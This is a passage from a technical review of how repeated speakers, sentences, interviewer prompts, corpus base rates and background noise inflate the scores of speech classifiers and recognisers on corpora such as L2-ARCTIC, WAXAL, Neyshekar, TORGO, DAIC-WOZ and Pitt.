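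Four more speaker-disjoint models, which He and Beigi trained with settings close to those of the public classifier, give an estimate of the effect of the other changes. They averaged 80.3% on new L2-ARCTIC speakers and 62.2% on outside recordings. Repeated voices cannot explain this further drop of 18 points, since all the speakers were new in both tests. This estimate is better than subtracting 19 from 55, because those two drops come from different models. It is still rough, because the outside test set appears, from the published percentages, to have had only 76 recordings, and the four models' scores on it ranged from 47% to 71%.

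A model can still learn the 18 voices in the speaker-disjoint training set and the accent that goes with each, just as it could still learn the training sentences in CLSE. It might then label a new speaker with the accent of the most similar training voice, which would often be correct. A model could therefore score 81.4% while having learned less about accents in general than readers might infer from that score.

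### What the shared sentences leave uncontrolled

The speakers in L2-ARCTIC read from the same list of sentences, so a held-out speaker mostly reads sentences that are already in the training data. Speakers of all six accents read each sentence, so the model cannot identify an accent from the words alone, but the repetition can still make accents easier to detect. A model trained on 18 people saying the same words can more easily separate differences in how they pronounce a vowel from differences between words. The 81.4% may therefore overstate accuracy on new speakers saying new sentences, and unfamiliar text may account for part of the drop on outside recordings.

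A stricter split that holds out six speakers and a fifth of the sentences could test this. It would leave about 60% of the recordings for training and 5%, about 1,300, for testing. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers could train a second model on the same number of recordings from the same 18 speakers, but include the test sentences, and compare the two models on the same test recordings.

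### Adding outside recordings

He and Beigi also tried to make the classifier more robust by training it on other collections. Models trained only on outside recordings did very well on similar recordings but scored below 17% on L2-ARCTIC, about what guessing among six accents would give. The models had probably learned features of those collections. Combining L2-ARCTIC with outside data raised accuracy on held-out L2-ARCTIC speakers by an average of 1.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.1).

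The outside data were very unbalanced, so He and Beigi next built a balanced training set from L2-ARCTIC and 3,000 recordings each of two new accents, British Isles and Singaporean English. They had enough data to do this for only two of the four groups of held-out speakers. Accuracy on L2-ARCTIC rose from 86.2% to 87.9% for one group and from 74.6% to 76.2% for the other. On a separate set of outside recordings, it rose from 42% to 68% for the first group. But that set covers all eight accents, and the original model had no label for the two new ones, so it could not classify those recordings correctly. The 26-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how well either model recognises the original six accents.

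The balanced training set also created a new shortcut. All the recordings with the original six accents came from L2-ARCTIC, and all the others were British or Singaporean. A model could therefore learn to give one of the two new labels to anything that did not sound like an L2-ARCTIC recording. In He and Beigi's other outside test, the six-accent model scored 71% and the eight-accent model 4%, which suggests that this happened. They caution that these scores are not directly comparable, because the labels and test recordings may differ. But their combined scores for L2-ARCTIC and outside data exactly match what we would expect if both models were tested on the same 76 outside recordings, with the six-accent model getting 54 right and the eight-accent model 3.

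Their last attempt used *pseudo-labelling*, in which one model (the teacher) labels new recordings and a second (the student) trains on those labels and the original data. They kept only labels with a teacher probability of at least 95%, and no more than 500 per accent. Both students did worse than their teachers. The six-accent student scored 83.0% on L2-ARCTIC, compared with its teacher's 86.2%, and 38% on the separate outside set, compared with 42%. The eight-accent student scored 85.0% on L2-ARCTIC, compared with 87.9%, and 58% on the outside set, compared with 68%. A teacher that relies on a shortcut can give a wrong label a high probability, and a confidence threshold does not remove such errors. The six-accent teacher had to assign British and Singaporean speakers to one of its six categories. The eight-accent teacher's confident labels were mostly British or Singaporean, as one would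 expect if it had learned to identify the corpus.

### Repeated speakers in African speech recognition

A speech recogniser can benefit from having heard a speaker before, because it may have adapted to that person's pronunciation, microphone or favourite words, but it still has to work out what the person said. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) measured how much familiar speakers help in *WAXAL*. They asked people to describe pictures in 19 African languages and transcribed about 2,340 hours of their speech. For 13 of the languages, they first split the recordings into training and test data at random, and later made new splits in which no speaker appeared in both. The table gives the average word error rate (WER) for these languages in per cent.

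| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random split | Speaker-disjoint split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n 2B | 94.4 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 3.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 113.9 | 46.1 | 48.1 | 2.0 |
| MMS-1B-all | 51.5 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 2.1 |

Gemma 3n is a language model that accepts audio, and MMS is a speech model for more than a thousand languages. Despite their very different designs, removing the overlap raised both models' error rates by only 2 to 3 points. The new splits also changed which recordings were in the test sets, so differences in the recordings' difficulty could explain some of the change. Each of these languages has 165 to 240 speakers, far more than the four per accent in L2-ARCTIC, so a model trained on most of those speakers learns from a wide range of voices.

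Diack and colleagues conclude that over 94% of the improvement from fine-tuning remains when the speakers are new. This holds for Gemma (94%) and Whisper (97%), but the same calculation gives only 82% for MMS, which had less to gain because it already knew most of the languages. (Its score before fine-tuning leaves out two languages it did not support, so the 82% is approximate.)

Changing the corpus raised WER more than changing the speakers did. For six languages, Diack and colleagues compared versions of MMS fine-tuned on WAXAL with versions fine-tuned on FLEURS, a corpus of people reading sentences from Wikipedia. Training on the other corpus raised the average WER by about 7 points on the WAXAL test sets and 6 on the FLEURS test sets. On WAXAL, the WER of the version trained on FLEURS was 16 points higher than that of the version trained on WAXAL for Luganda, but 4 points lower for Lingala.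 The original MMS had also been trained on FLEURS, so FLEURS was not entirely new to the versions fine-tuned on WAXAL.

Keeping speakers apart can exclude much of a conversational corpus, because the same interviewers talk to many people. Gedeon, Barta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Conversational Hungarian ASR*, kept only 85 hours when no speaker could appear in both training and test data. They kept 200 hours when only the main speakers had to be separate and interviewers and conversation partners could recur. Fine-tuning their best model lowered its WER on the test set by 2.5 points with the smaller corpus and 3.7 with the larger one. They could not tell how much of the extra gain came from familiar voices and how much from the additional data, and the two test sets also differed. Scoring the main speakers separately would help, because their voices are new in both versions. If familiar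 voices were responsible, the extra gain should be mostly in the interviewers' and partners' speech.

### Do repeated sentences help a speech recogniser?

Repeated sentences seem more likely than repeated speakers to inflate a speech recogniser's score, because a repeated sentence always has the same transcript. *Neyshekar* (Amirivojdan, Nadiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a Persian corpus that can be used to test this. The corpus has 62,279 recordings of 34,541 different sentences, read by 190 volunteers. No speaker is in both the training and test sets, but 63.8% of the 2,149 test recordings repeat a sentence from the training set. The other 777 form a test subset of unseen sentences.

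The models made fewer errors on the unseen sentences, although they should have made more if they had relied on memorised ones. The table gives WER in per cent, averaged over three runs for the fine-tuned models. These models were fine-tuned on about 32 hours of either Neyshekar or Common Voice, a corpus in which volunteers also read sentences aloud. XLS-R is a self-supervised multilingual model.

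| Model | Fine-tuning | Full test set | Unseen sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | None | 62.67 | 57.73 | −4.94 |
| Whisper large-v3 | None | 19.89 | 18.67 | −1.22 |
| MMS-1B-all | None | 23.09 | 21.73 | −1.36 |
| Whisper small | Common Voice | 27.02 | 24.96 | −2.06 |
| Whisper small | Neyshekar | 17.56 | 15.85 | −1.71 |
| XLS-R | Common Voice | 45.14 | 44.18 | −0.96 |
| XLS-R | Neyshekar | 33.59 | 32.45 | −1.14 |

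The unseen subset is easier even for models that were not trained on Neyshekar, so its recordings must be easier for reasons unrelated to that training. Amirivojdan and colleagues note that it differs in sentence length, vocabulary and the mix of formal and informal language. The lower error rates therefore do not rule out an effect of repetition, which could have helped on the repeated sentences by less than the difference in difficulty.

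The version of Whisper small trained on Common Voice can serve as a control. Its training gave it no particular reason to do better on the sentences that Neyshekar repeats, so its improvement of 2.06 points estimates how much easier the unseen subset is. The version trained on Neyshekar improved by only 1.71 points. If repeated sentences had helped it on the full test set, its improvement on the unseen subset would be smaller in just this way. The estimated benefit is

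(27.02 − 24.96) − (17.56 − 15.85) = 0.35 points.

Training on Neyshekar instead of Common Voice lowered Whisper's WER by 9.46 points on the full test set and by 9.11 points on unseen sentences, so nearly all of the advantage of training on the same corpus remains when the sentences are new. Much of it also carries over to PSRB, an independent collection of Persian speech. On a public sample of 344 PSRB recordings, the model trained on Neyshekar did 8.2 points better.

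### How far to trust the estimate

The 0.35 points are small enough to be noise. Pairing the three training runs of each version gives estimates between 0.1 and 0.5. For XLS-R, the calculation gives −0.18, which would mean that repetition made the model slightly worse.

The result also depends on measuring the change in points. In relative terms, Whisper's WER was 7.6% lower on unseen sentences after training on Common Voice and 9.7% lower after training on Neyshekar. If easier sentences reduce every model's errors by the same proportion, repetition did not help. Measuring in points gives the larger estimate of the benefit, so repeated sentences appear to have improved the model's performance on the full test set by at most 0.35 points.

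The benefit for an individual repeated sentence could be larger, because the average includes sentences that the models were not trained on. The full test set includes the unseen recordings, so a benefit of 0.35 points overall would be about 0.55 points on the seen ones. "Seen" also means only that the sentence is somewhere in the full training set of 58,244 recordings, and the 32-hour models were trained on just 20,429 of them. If these were a random selection, a sentence with one reading in the full set had a 35% chance of being included, and a sentence with two had a 58% chance. If the models were trained on about half of the repeated sentences, the benefit for each of those would be around one point of WER.

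Amirivojdan and colleagues also trained Whisper small on different amounts of Neyshekar, which gives a rough check on the dilution. Five hours of training data could have contained only a small share of the repeated sentences, while the full 92 hours contained practically all of them. If familiarity mattered much, the unseen subset should have lost some of its advantage as the training data grew. Its WER was 9.3% lower than that of the full test set with 5 hours (29.48 against 32.49) and 8.8% lower with 92 hours (10.66 against 11.69). The gap reached 12% at intermediate amounts, with no clear trend. These are single runs, but they show no sign of a large benefit that the 32-hour experiment missed.

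The estimate has two other limits. The control works only if whatever makes the unseen subset easier helps both versions of Whisper equally, but a model trained on Neyshekar may have learned some kinds of sentence better than others. The subset also excludes only exact sentence matches. An unseen test sentence can still share long phrases with the training data, so the estimate leaves out any benefit from familiar phrases.

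### Dysarthric speech: few speakers and few prompts

Repetition is much heavier in the corpora for *dysarthria*, a speech disorder in which nervous system damage makes it hard to control the muscles used in speaking. *Exploring appropriate acoustic and language modelling choices for continuous dysarthric speech recognition* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) points out that the common corpora either contain only isolated words or come from projects with aims other than speech recognition.

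UASpeech is a corpus of isolated words read by 16 people with dysarthria and 13 without. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (Muller and Roberts, 2026) gives the vocabulary as 449 words. The corpus has three blocks of words. According to *Cross-lingual Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Improved Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2022), 155 words appear in every block: 100 common words, 19 computer commands, the ten digits and the 26 words of the radio alphabet. Each block also has 100 uncommon words of its own. Researchers usually train on the first and third blocks from all speakers and test on the second block from the speakers with dysarthria, so the training data include all the test speakers and 61% of the test words.

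This design allows familiar and new words to be compared, and *Recent Progress in the CUHK Dysarthric Speech Recognition System* (2022) reports results for each group separately. But the new words are all uncommon, while the familiar words include digits and simple commands. As with Neyshekar, a fair comparison needs a control, such as the same recordings transcribed by a model that was not trained on UASpeech.

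Some researchers deliberately remove the difference between training and test words. *Use of Speech Impairment Severity for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2023) reports that end-to-end recognisers, which use one network to turn sound into text, are sensitive to how well the training data cover the test material. It therefore also trains on the second block as read by the speakers without dysarthria, so every test word appears in the training data. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) does the same. This can be a reasonable test for a device that one person controls with a fixed set of commands, since the voice and words stay the same, but it is a poor test for dictation.

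TORGO, a corpus of words and sentences from eight speakers with dysarthria and seven without, has no official training and test split. Leung, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Augmentation for Dysarthric Automatic Speech Recognition by Text-to-Dysarthric-Speech Synthesis*, cite a count of 951 to 969 different utterances among 16,158 recordings. They say all speakers were given the same prompts, though some did not complete them all. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cautions that the prompts were not identical for everyone, so differences between speakers' scores may partly reflect what they read. One common split puts two-thirds of the dysarthric recordings in training, and *Exploiting Cross Domain Acoustic-to-articulatory Inverted Features For Disordered Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that the resulting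 overlap in spoken content is 50%. Holding out one speaker at a time keeps the test speaker's voice out of the training data, but most of the text that speaker reads still appears there.

Models can learn this text. In *Enhancing AAC Software for Dysarthric Speakers in e-Health Settings*, Hui, Zhang and Mohan (2024) found that a model for correcting a recogniser's errors had memorised TORGO transcripts because the prompts overlapped. Muller and Roberts report a related failure in recognisers they adapted to dysarthric speech by changing only the layers nearest the input. For speakers with especially unusual voices, these recognisers sometimes produced fluent text that was typical of the corpus but unrelated to the recording, even when the original model had transcribed the recording correctly.

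The closest thing to a comparison with and without shared prompts comes from two separate studies of TORGO. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, reserved 97 of 482 prompts for testing and excluded them from every speaker's training data. Leung and colleagues held out speakers but not prompts. Both studies fine-tuned Whisper on speech from other people with dysarthria, then tested it on a new speaker. The table gives WER in per cent, averaged over speakers.

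| Study | Model | Test prompts in training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raja and colleagues | Whisper small | No | 70.9 | 49.3 | 31% |
| Leung and colleagues | Whisper medium | Mostly | 91.2 | 57.8 | 37% |

Fine-tuning removed nearly a third of the errors even with new speakers and new prompts, so the models had learned something useful about dysarthric speech in general. The slightly larger reduction with shared prompts could come from the familiar text, but the studies also used different models, recordings and ways of preparing the data.

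Leung and colleagues then added synthetic dysarthric speech to the training data, and the average WER fell from 57.8% to 20.7%. They generated this speech from the transcripts of all the recordings, including those of the test sentences. They had also trained the speech generator on all eight speakers with dysarthria, including the one later used for testing. The improvement may therefore come partly from familiar text and voices. Part of the average gain also came from reducing inserted words for one speaker. That speaker's WER had been 146%, which is possible only if the recogniser inserted many words that the speaker never said, and a small amount of synthetic speech reduced it to 25%.

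Familiar speakers matter much more in Raja and colleagues' study than in WAXAL. Further fine-tuning on recordings of the test speaker reduced the models' average WER on unseen prompts from 49.3% to 36.5%, or to 32.6% for the best versions. The benefit depended on how unusual the person's speech was. For a man with severe dysarthria, a model fine-tuned on his own speech had a WER of 43%, while models fine-tuned on one of the other speakers had 65% to 84%. For a man with mild dysarthria, the model fine-tuned on his speech had a WER of 7%, and the others had 6% to 13%. Training on a person's recordings can therefore help a speech recogniser even when the test prompts are new, if the person pronounces words in ways that the model could not have learned from others.

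### What decides the size of the effect

Repetition inflates a score most when the repeated item fully determines the label. Each speaker in L2-ARCTIC has one accent, so a model that recognises the speaker can identify the accent. Recognising a speaker in WAXAL makes the words only a little easier to identify, because the speaker can say anything. Testing on new speakers had a similarly small effect on command recognition in Fluent Speech Commands, where the voice does not reveal the command either.

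But repeating sentences in Neyshekar made hardly any difference, even though a sentence fully determines its transcript. This is partly because the training set has 33,357 different sentences, with fewer than two readings of each on average. Memorising them all would be difficult and would help the model little, because it can already work out most of the words from their sounds. L2-ARCTIC has only 24 voices, with about 1,100 recordings of each, so learning the voices may well be easier than learning what the speakers of each accent have in common. An accent corpus with thousands of speakers should be much less vulnerable to this problem, even though each speaker would still have only one accent.

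For the same reason, speech recognition may be more vulnerable when the vocabulary is small. The usual UASpeech training set has 99,195 recordings of about 355 different words, or roughly 280 per word. A model can treat that task as choosing from a list. It can do the same with the 248 phrases of Fluent Speech Commands, where accuracy fell sharply on new phrases.

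## Depression, dementia and Parkinson's disease: repeated questions and pooled corpora

A person's diagnosis is normally the same in all of their recordings, so a model that recognises a speaker from the training data can reproduce that speaker's label. Keeping each speaker's recordings entirely in either the training or the test data prevents this, but *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), a review, found that dementia studies using speech rarely state explicitly that they did so. Even with such a split, models can learn to predict a diagnosis from the questions an interviewer repeats, the proportion of patients each team recruited, or the background noise of a recording.

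### Repeated wording: what an interviewer's questions reveal

In the DAIC-WOZ depression interviews, participants talk to Ellie, an animated character on a screen. A human operator in another room chooses her lines from a list of 191 prompts, including general questions, requests to continue, expressions of sympathy and short responses such as "uh huh". Before the interview, participants complete the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms in the previous two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 24, and researchers usually label people who score 10 or more as depressed.

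Because the list is fixed, almost everything Ellie says in a test interview also occurs in the training interviews. The repetition matters because the operator chooses follow-up questions to suit the participant's answers. Ellie may ask anyone whether they have been diagnosed with depression, but "how long ago were you diagnosed" makes sense only after a yes. Suppose she asks about current therapy in 80% of the interviews with depressed participants and 20% of the others. A model that labels participants as depressed whenever this question appears would be right 80% of the time without using anything the participants said.

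Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested how much Ellie's prompts reveal about whether a participant is depressed. They used Longformer, a version of BERT for long texts, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links words to each other and to the interviews they occur in. They trained the models on 107 interviews and evaluated them on 35 others, 12 of them with depressed participants. One version of each model was trained on the participant's turns and another on Ellie's. They also combined the two versions, labelling a person depressed only if both did. The table gives the F1 averaged over the depressed and healthy groups, and the number of errors that reproduces the published scores.

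| Model | Text | Average F1 | Errors in 35 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 5 |
| Longformer | Both | 0.79 | 6 |
| GCN | Participant | 0.85 | 5 |
| GCN | Ellie | 0.88 | 4 |
| GCN | Both | 0.90 | 3 |

Ellie uses only 232 different words in the training interviews, while the participants use 5,858. Labelling every participant healthy would give an average F1 of about 0.40, so her lines clearly contain information about the label. The scores are much weaker evidence that her lines are more informative than the participants' answers. For the GCN, each step from 0.85 to 0.88 to 0.90 is a difference of one interview.

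The results also cast doubt on earlier comparisons. Burdisso and colleagues list published systems that use only the participant's words, with F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.84, and text systems that use both speakers, with scores of 0.77 to 0.86. A model can score 0.84 or 0.88 without seeing any answers, which suggests that Ellie's questions themselves help predict depression. Researchers had thought that including the questions improved scores by giving models context for interpreting the answers.

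### Where the models look

The GCN gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed group, so Burdisso and colleagues could find the words each model relied on and plot where they occurred in each interview. The participant model's words were spread over the whole conversation, while the Ellie model's were concentrated in a narrow band after the midpoint, where Ellie asks about past experience with mental health problems.

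In one interview, the Ellie model relied on only four questions. It did not use "have you been diagnosed with depression", which Ellie can ask participants with or without a diagnosis. This participant had been diagnosed at about age ten and had left therapy as a teenager. The label, however, concerns symptoms in the previous two weeks, and a history of treatment makes current depression more likely but does not prove it.

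An experiment with half-interviews supports the plots. Burdisso and colleagues trained and tested the Ellie version of Longformer on only one half of each interview. Its F1 was 0.84 with the second half, the same as with the full text, and 0.60 with the first. The participant version's F1 differed less between halves, at 0.73 with the second and 0.67 with the first.

Models that have not trained on the corpus get much less from the interviewer's prompts. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, asked 11 open language models to fill in the PHQ-8 from the DAIC-WOZ transcripts. Their median AUC was 0.59 with only the interviewer's turns, compared with 0.75 across 880 combinations of model, instructions and scoring method that included the participant's words. AUC and F1 are not directly comparable, and these models had at most 21 billion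 parameters, so stronger ones might infer more from Ellie's questions. Still, the low figure suggests that much of the trained models' success came from learning how this particular interviewer behaves with depressed people.

Using the follow-up questions is sometimes reasonable, because they reflect what the participant has just said and a clinician reading the transcript would draw the same inference. But a model that depends on them works only with an interviewer who asks the same things in the same circumstances. Its results also give little evidence that depression can be recognised from a person's language, which many of these studies set out to test.

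### Other interview corpora

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on two more corpora. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ with a fully automatic interviewer. ANDROIDS contains Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls, in which the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The table gives average F1.

| Test data | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | GCN, participant | GCN, interviewer |
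|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ANDROIDS, five folds | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The DAIC-WOZ development set is the same 35 interviews that Burdisso and colleagues used. On the 47 test interviews, the GCN still scores 0.03 higher with the interviewer's turns than with the participant's, but Longformer scores higher with the participant's. Both GCN scores also fall by 0.26. This drop is better explained by how Watawana and colleagues chose their models. They tried several versions of each and kept the one that did best on the development set, which favors versions that happened to suit those 35 people. The failure of a shortcut is an unlikely cause, because a shortcut should keep working on new interviews from the same corpus. On the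 E-DAIC test set, Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's turns and 0.40 with the participant's.

In both English corpora, the interviewer GCN relied mainly on three prompts: how the person copes, whether they still go to therapy, and whether they find it useful. In ANDROIDS, it relied on questions about family, work and the past week. It is less clear why these questions would reveal a diagnosis, since they seem suitable for anyone and the interviewers were supposed to say little.

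The transcripts may partly explain the score of 0.98 on ANDROIDS. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, and E-DAIC has them only for the participants, so Watawana and colleagues treated the stretches between the participant's turns as the interviewer's speech and transcribed them with Whisper. In one of their E-DAIC excerpts, the interviewer's transcript includes "Thanks for watching!" in the middle of a conversation about emotions. Speech recognisers can invent such phrases when they process near-silence. If the recordings of patients and controls differed in their pauses or background noise, the invented phrases could differ too, and a text model could learn them. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that transcription errors may affect the comparison. The score therefore shows that something in the interviewer's segments reveals the label in ANDROIDS, but it may not be the choice of questions.

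The simplest remedy is to remove the interviewer's turns, but a participant's answer can still reveal the question. *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection* (Zhang and Poellabauer, 2025) keeps the questions and trains the model to rely on them less. A language model first sorts each question into one of seven types, such as "open-ended", "supportive" or "specific probing". During training, a second classifier learns to predict the question type from the main model's internal representation of each exchange. The main model receives the reverse of that classifier's learning signal, so it learns to predict depression while making the question type hard to recover.

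The types are broad, however, so hiding a question's type need not hide the question. A question about how long ago someone received a diagnosis could share a type with many harmless questions. Zhang and Poellabauer also enlarge the DAIC-WOZ training data with interviews in which GPT-4o has reworded the participant's answers but left Ellie's questions unchanged, which repeats her prompts even more often. They compare their model with earlier ones by five-fold cross-validation within each corpus. Higher scores would not show that the model had stopped using the prompts, because the prompts also predict the label in the test folds.

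### Recruitment: base rates in pooled corpora

Clinical corpora are small, so researchers often pool several of them. They may then split the pooled data by speaker, so that the training and test sets contain different people but recordings from the same corpora. If one corpus has a higher rate of depression than another, a model can do better than chance by identifying which corpus a recording comes from, as the pneumonia detector did with hospitals.

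Polak and colleagues calculate how well a model could do from corpus membership alone. Suppose it gives every person a score equal to the base rate of their corpus. In the AUC, a tie between a depressed person and a healthy one counts as half. Let corpus k contain P_k depressed and N_k healthy people and have base rate p_k, and let P and N be the totals over all corpora. The depressed person comes from corpus j and the healthy one from corpus k in P_j · N_k of the P · N possible pairs. The model ranks such a pair correctly if p_j is higher than p_k, and ties if they are equal, as they always are when both people come from the same corpus. The corpus-only AUC is therefore

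AUC = (W + T/2) / (P · N),

where W is the sum of P_j · N_k over all combinations with p_j > p_k, and T is the same sum over those with p_j = p_k.

For example, two corpora might each contain 100 people, with 50 depressed people in corpus A and 10 in corpus B.

| Depressed person from | Healthy person from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 4,500 |
| A | A | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 |
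| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| B | A | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 |
| Total | | 8,400 | 6,200 |

The detector cannot tell a depressed person from a healthy one within either corpus, yet its AUC is 6,200/8,400, or 0.738, which might look promising in a published paper.

Polak and colleagues pooled five depression corpora, with 150 depressed and 440 healthy speakers. Predicting depression from the corpus alone gives an AUC of 0.697. Much of that AUC comes from ANDROIDS, where 52% of the speakers are depressed, compared with 11% to 29% in the others. The share is high because the creators of ANDROIDS recruited patients and then matched controls to them, not because depression is that common among Italian speakers.

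Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting the corpus-only AUC from a model's score. On the two corpora in the example, a perfect detector would score 1.0, and subtracting 0.738 would leave 0.262 even if the detector made no use of corpus membership. The corpus-only AUC measures how well a model could score by identifying the corpus alone. A model can score higher than this, and other tests must establish whether it relied on corpus membership.

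### Do speech models use the base rates?

A simple classifier identified the corpus with 97.5% to 99.8% accuracy across six representations of the audio. This is not surprising, as the corpora cover three languages and several speaking tasks.

Polak and colleagues then trained depression classifiers on the same representations. They tested the classifiers by five-fold cross-validation on the pooled speakers and by leave-one-corpus-out. In the second test, the base rates of the training corpora cannot help a classifier rank people within the held-out corpus. They had cut Ellie's voice out of the DAIC-WOZ recordings, so her prompts cannot have influenced the results. The table gives AUC.

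| Representation | Leave-one-corpus-out | Pooled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS | 0.475 | 0.629 | 0.154 |
| HuBERT | 0.456 | 0.665 | 0.208 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.467 | 0.675 | 0.208 |
| WavLM-Base+ | 0.472 | 0.680 | 0.209 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.461 | 0.681 | 0.220 |
| XLS-R | 0.434 | 0.725 | 0.291 |

The first representation, eGeMAPS, is a set of 88 hand-designed measures of pitch, loudness and voice quality, and the others come from self-supervised speech models. None of them did better than guessing on a new corpus. XLS-R had the highest pooled score and the lowest score on held-out corpora, so the pooled score would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for a new corpus.

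Something other than base rates could explain the difference between the two tests. Pooled training also includes other speakers from the test person's corpus, and because they share the language and the task, their recordings could help a model learn real signs of depression. The two tests also weighted the training data differently. Polak and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments.

In the first, they shuffled the depression labels within each corpus. This removes any link between a person's speech and their label but keeps each corpus's base rate of depression. Any remaining advantage in the pooled test must come from something other than detecting depression. The table gives the average for four self-supervised representations.

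| Corpora | Corpus-only AUC | Pooled minus leave-one-corpus-out, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mandarin corpora | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| With DAIC-WOZ added | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| With ANDROIDS added | 0.697 | 0.060 |

The advantage grows with the corpus-only AUC, as it should if the models use base rates. But there are only three sets of corpora, they overlap, and the effect is modest. With shuffled labels, a model that made full use of corpus membership would score around 0.70 on the pooled test and 0.50 on a held-out corpus, a difference of about 0.20. The observed difference was 0.06, well below both that and the differences of 0.21 to 0.29 for the self-supervised models with real labels. Shuffled labels are mostly noise, which may have kept the classifiers from fully learning the base rates, so 0.06 could be an underestimate.

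In the second experiment, they removed speakers until every corpus had a base rate of about 19%, which lowered the corpus-only AUC to 0.501. To control for the smaller sample, they separately removed a similar number of speakers while keeping the original base rates.

| Data | Speakers | Difference, eGeMAPS | Difference, WavLM-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 590 | 0.113 | 0.206 |
| Smaller sample, original base rates | 455 | 0.102 | 0.209 |
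| Equal base rates | 454 | −0.032 | 0.023 |

(The difference for eGeMAPS on the full data is smaller here than in the earlier table because it comes from a separate analysis.) The difference almost disappeared when the base rates were equal, but hardly changed when only the sample size was reduced. The 95% intervals are wide, at −0.106 to 0.042 for eGeMAPS and −0.067 to 0.115 for WavLM-Base, so a moderate difference could remain.

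This suggests that base rates matter much more than the shuffling indicated. One reason may be that equalising them changes which speakers are in the data as well as how many. To bring ANDROIDS down to 19% depressed, Polak and colleagues could keep only about 13 of its 58 depressed speakers alongside its 54 controls. If those clinically diagnosed patients were the easiest to recognise, removing most of them would lower the pooled score even for a model that ignored base rates. The control experiment does not rule this out, because it removed speakers from all the corpora in proportion.

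Polak and colleagues do not recommend discarding data in practice. They instead gave each depressed speaker in a corpus with base rate p a training weight of q/p, and each healthy speaker a weight of (1 − q)/(1 − p), where q is a target rate shared by all corpora. This halved the difference for eGeMAPS, from 0.113 to 0.052, but barely changed it for WavLM-Base, from 0.206 to 0.194. The smaller difference for eGeMAPS is not necessarily an improvement for users, since the difference can also shrink when the pooled score falls.

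Base rates also affect where to set the threshold for calling someone depressed. Lin took language models whose ratings had worked reasonably well on DAIC-WOZ, measured how far each model overestimated PHQ-8 scores in that corpus, and subtracted that amount from its ratings of 86 new interviews from E-DAIC. The median share of people flagged as depressed fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Thresholds set to match the DAIC-WOZ base rate did better and flagged 37%. But that base rate (30%) was close to the 34% in the new interviews, and the same thresholds could do much worse in a clinic where most patients are depressed.

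### Recording conditions: detecting dementia from silence

Many studies of dementia use the Pitt corpus, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls describe a drawing of a kitchen where a child is stealing cookies. Everyone describes the same picture, so similar words recur throughout, but this repetition does not reveal the diagnosis. (The corpus also has three tasks that only the patients performed. A model trained on all four could learn to recognise the task instead of the disease.)

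Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, found another cue in the corpus. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious movements. The team fine-tuned Wav2Vec 2.0 on different parts of the recordings, using only one recording per participant. For comparison, they used a Mandarin corpus in which speakers describe the same picture, and cleaned the Pitt recordings by reducing steady background noise and adjusting the volume. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

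| Part of the recording | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.2 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Participant's speech | 90.3 | 77.4 | 73.5 |
| Silence | 98.9 | 63.1 | 57.3 |

The model was most accurate when its input contained no speech. Liu and colleagues had joined the silent stretches of each recording and used only the first 35 seconds, so the model could not simply have counted the pauses. In another experiment, a model trained on the participants' speech and tested on the interviewers' speech identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in the Mandarin corpus. The most likely explanation is that the recordings of patients and controls have different background noise. Neither repeated voices nor repeated words can explain the result for silence.

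Cleaning removed almost all of the advantage of silence. About 63% of the selected participants had Alzheimer's disease, so an accuracy of 63.1% is roughly what a model would get by giving everyone that diagnosis. Accuracy on full recordings fell by 15 points, to a level similar to other corpora. Earlier studies that reported over 90% accuracy on the original recordings may therefore have largely been measuring the noise.

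### Does removing the noise help on another corpus?

In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on original and cleaned versions of Pitt and tested them on the Lu corpus, which has the same picture task but different people and recording conditions. The cleaned versions often produced better scores on Pitt itself, but the original recordings gave their main model its best result on Lu, an F1 of 0.745 averaged over the two groups. If the models had relied on the noise in Pitt, training on cleaned recordings should have improved their results on Lu.

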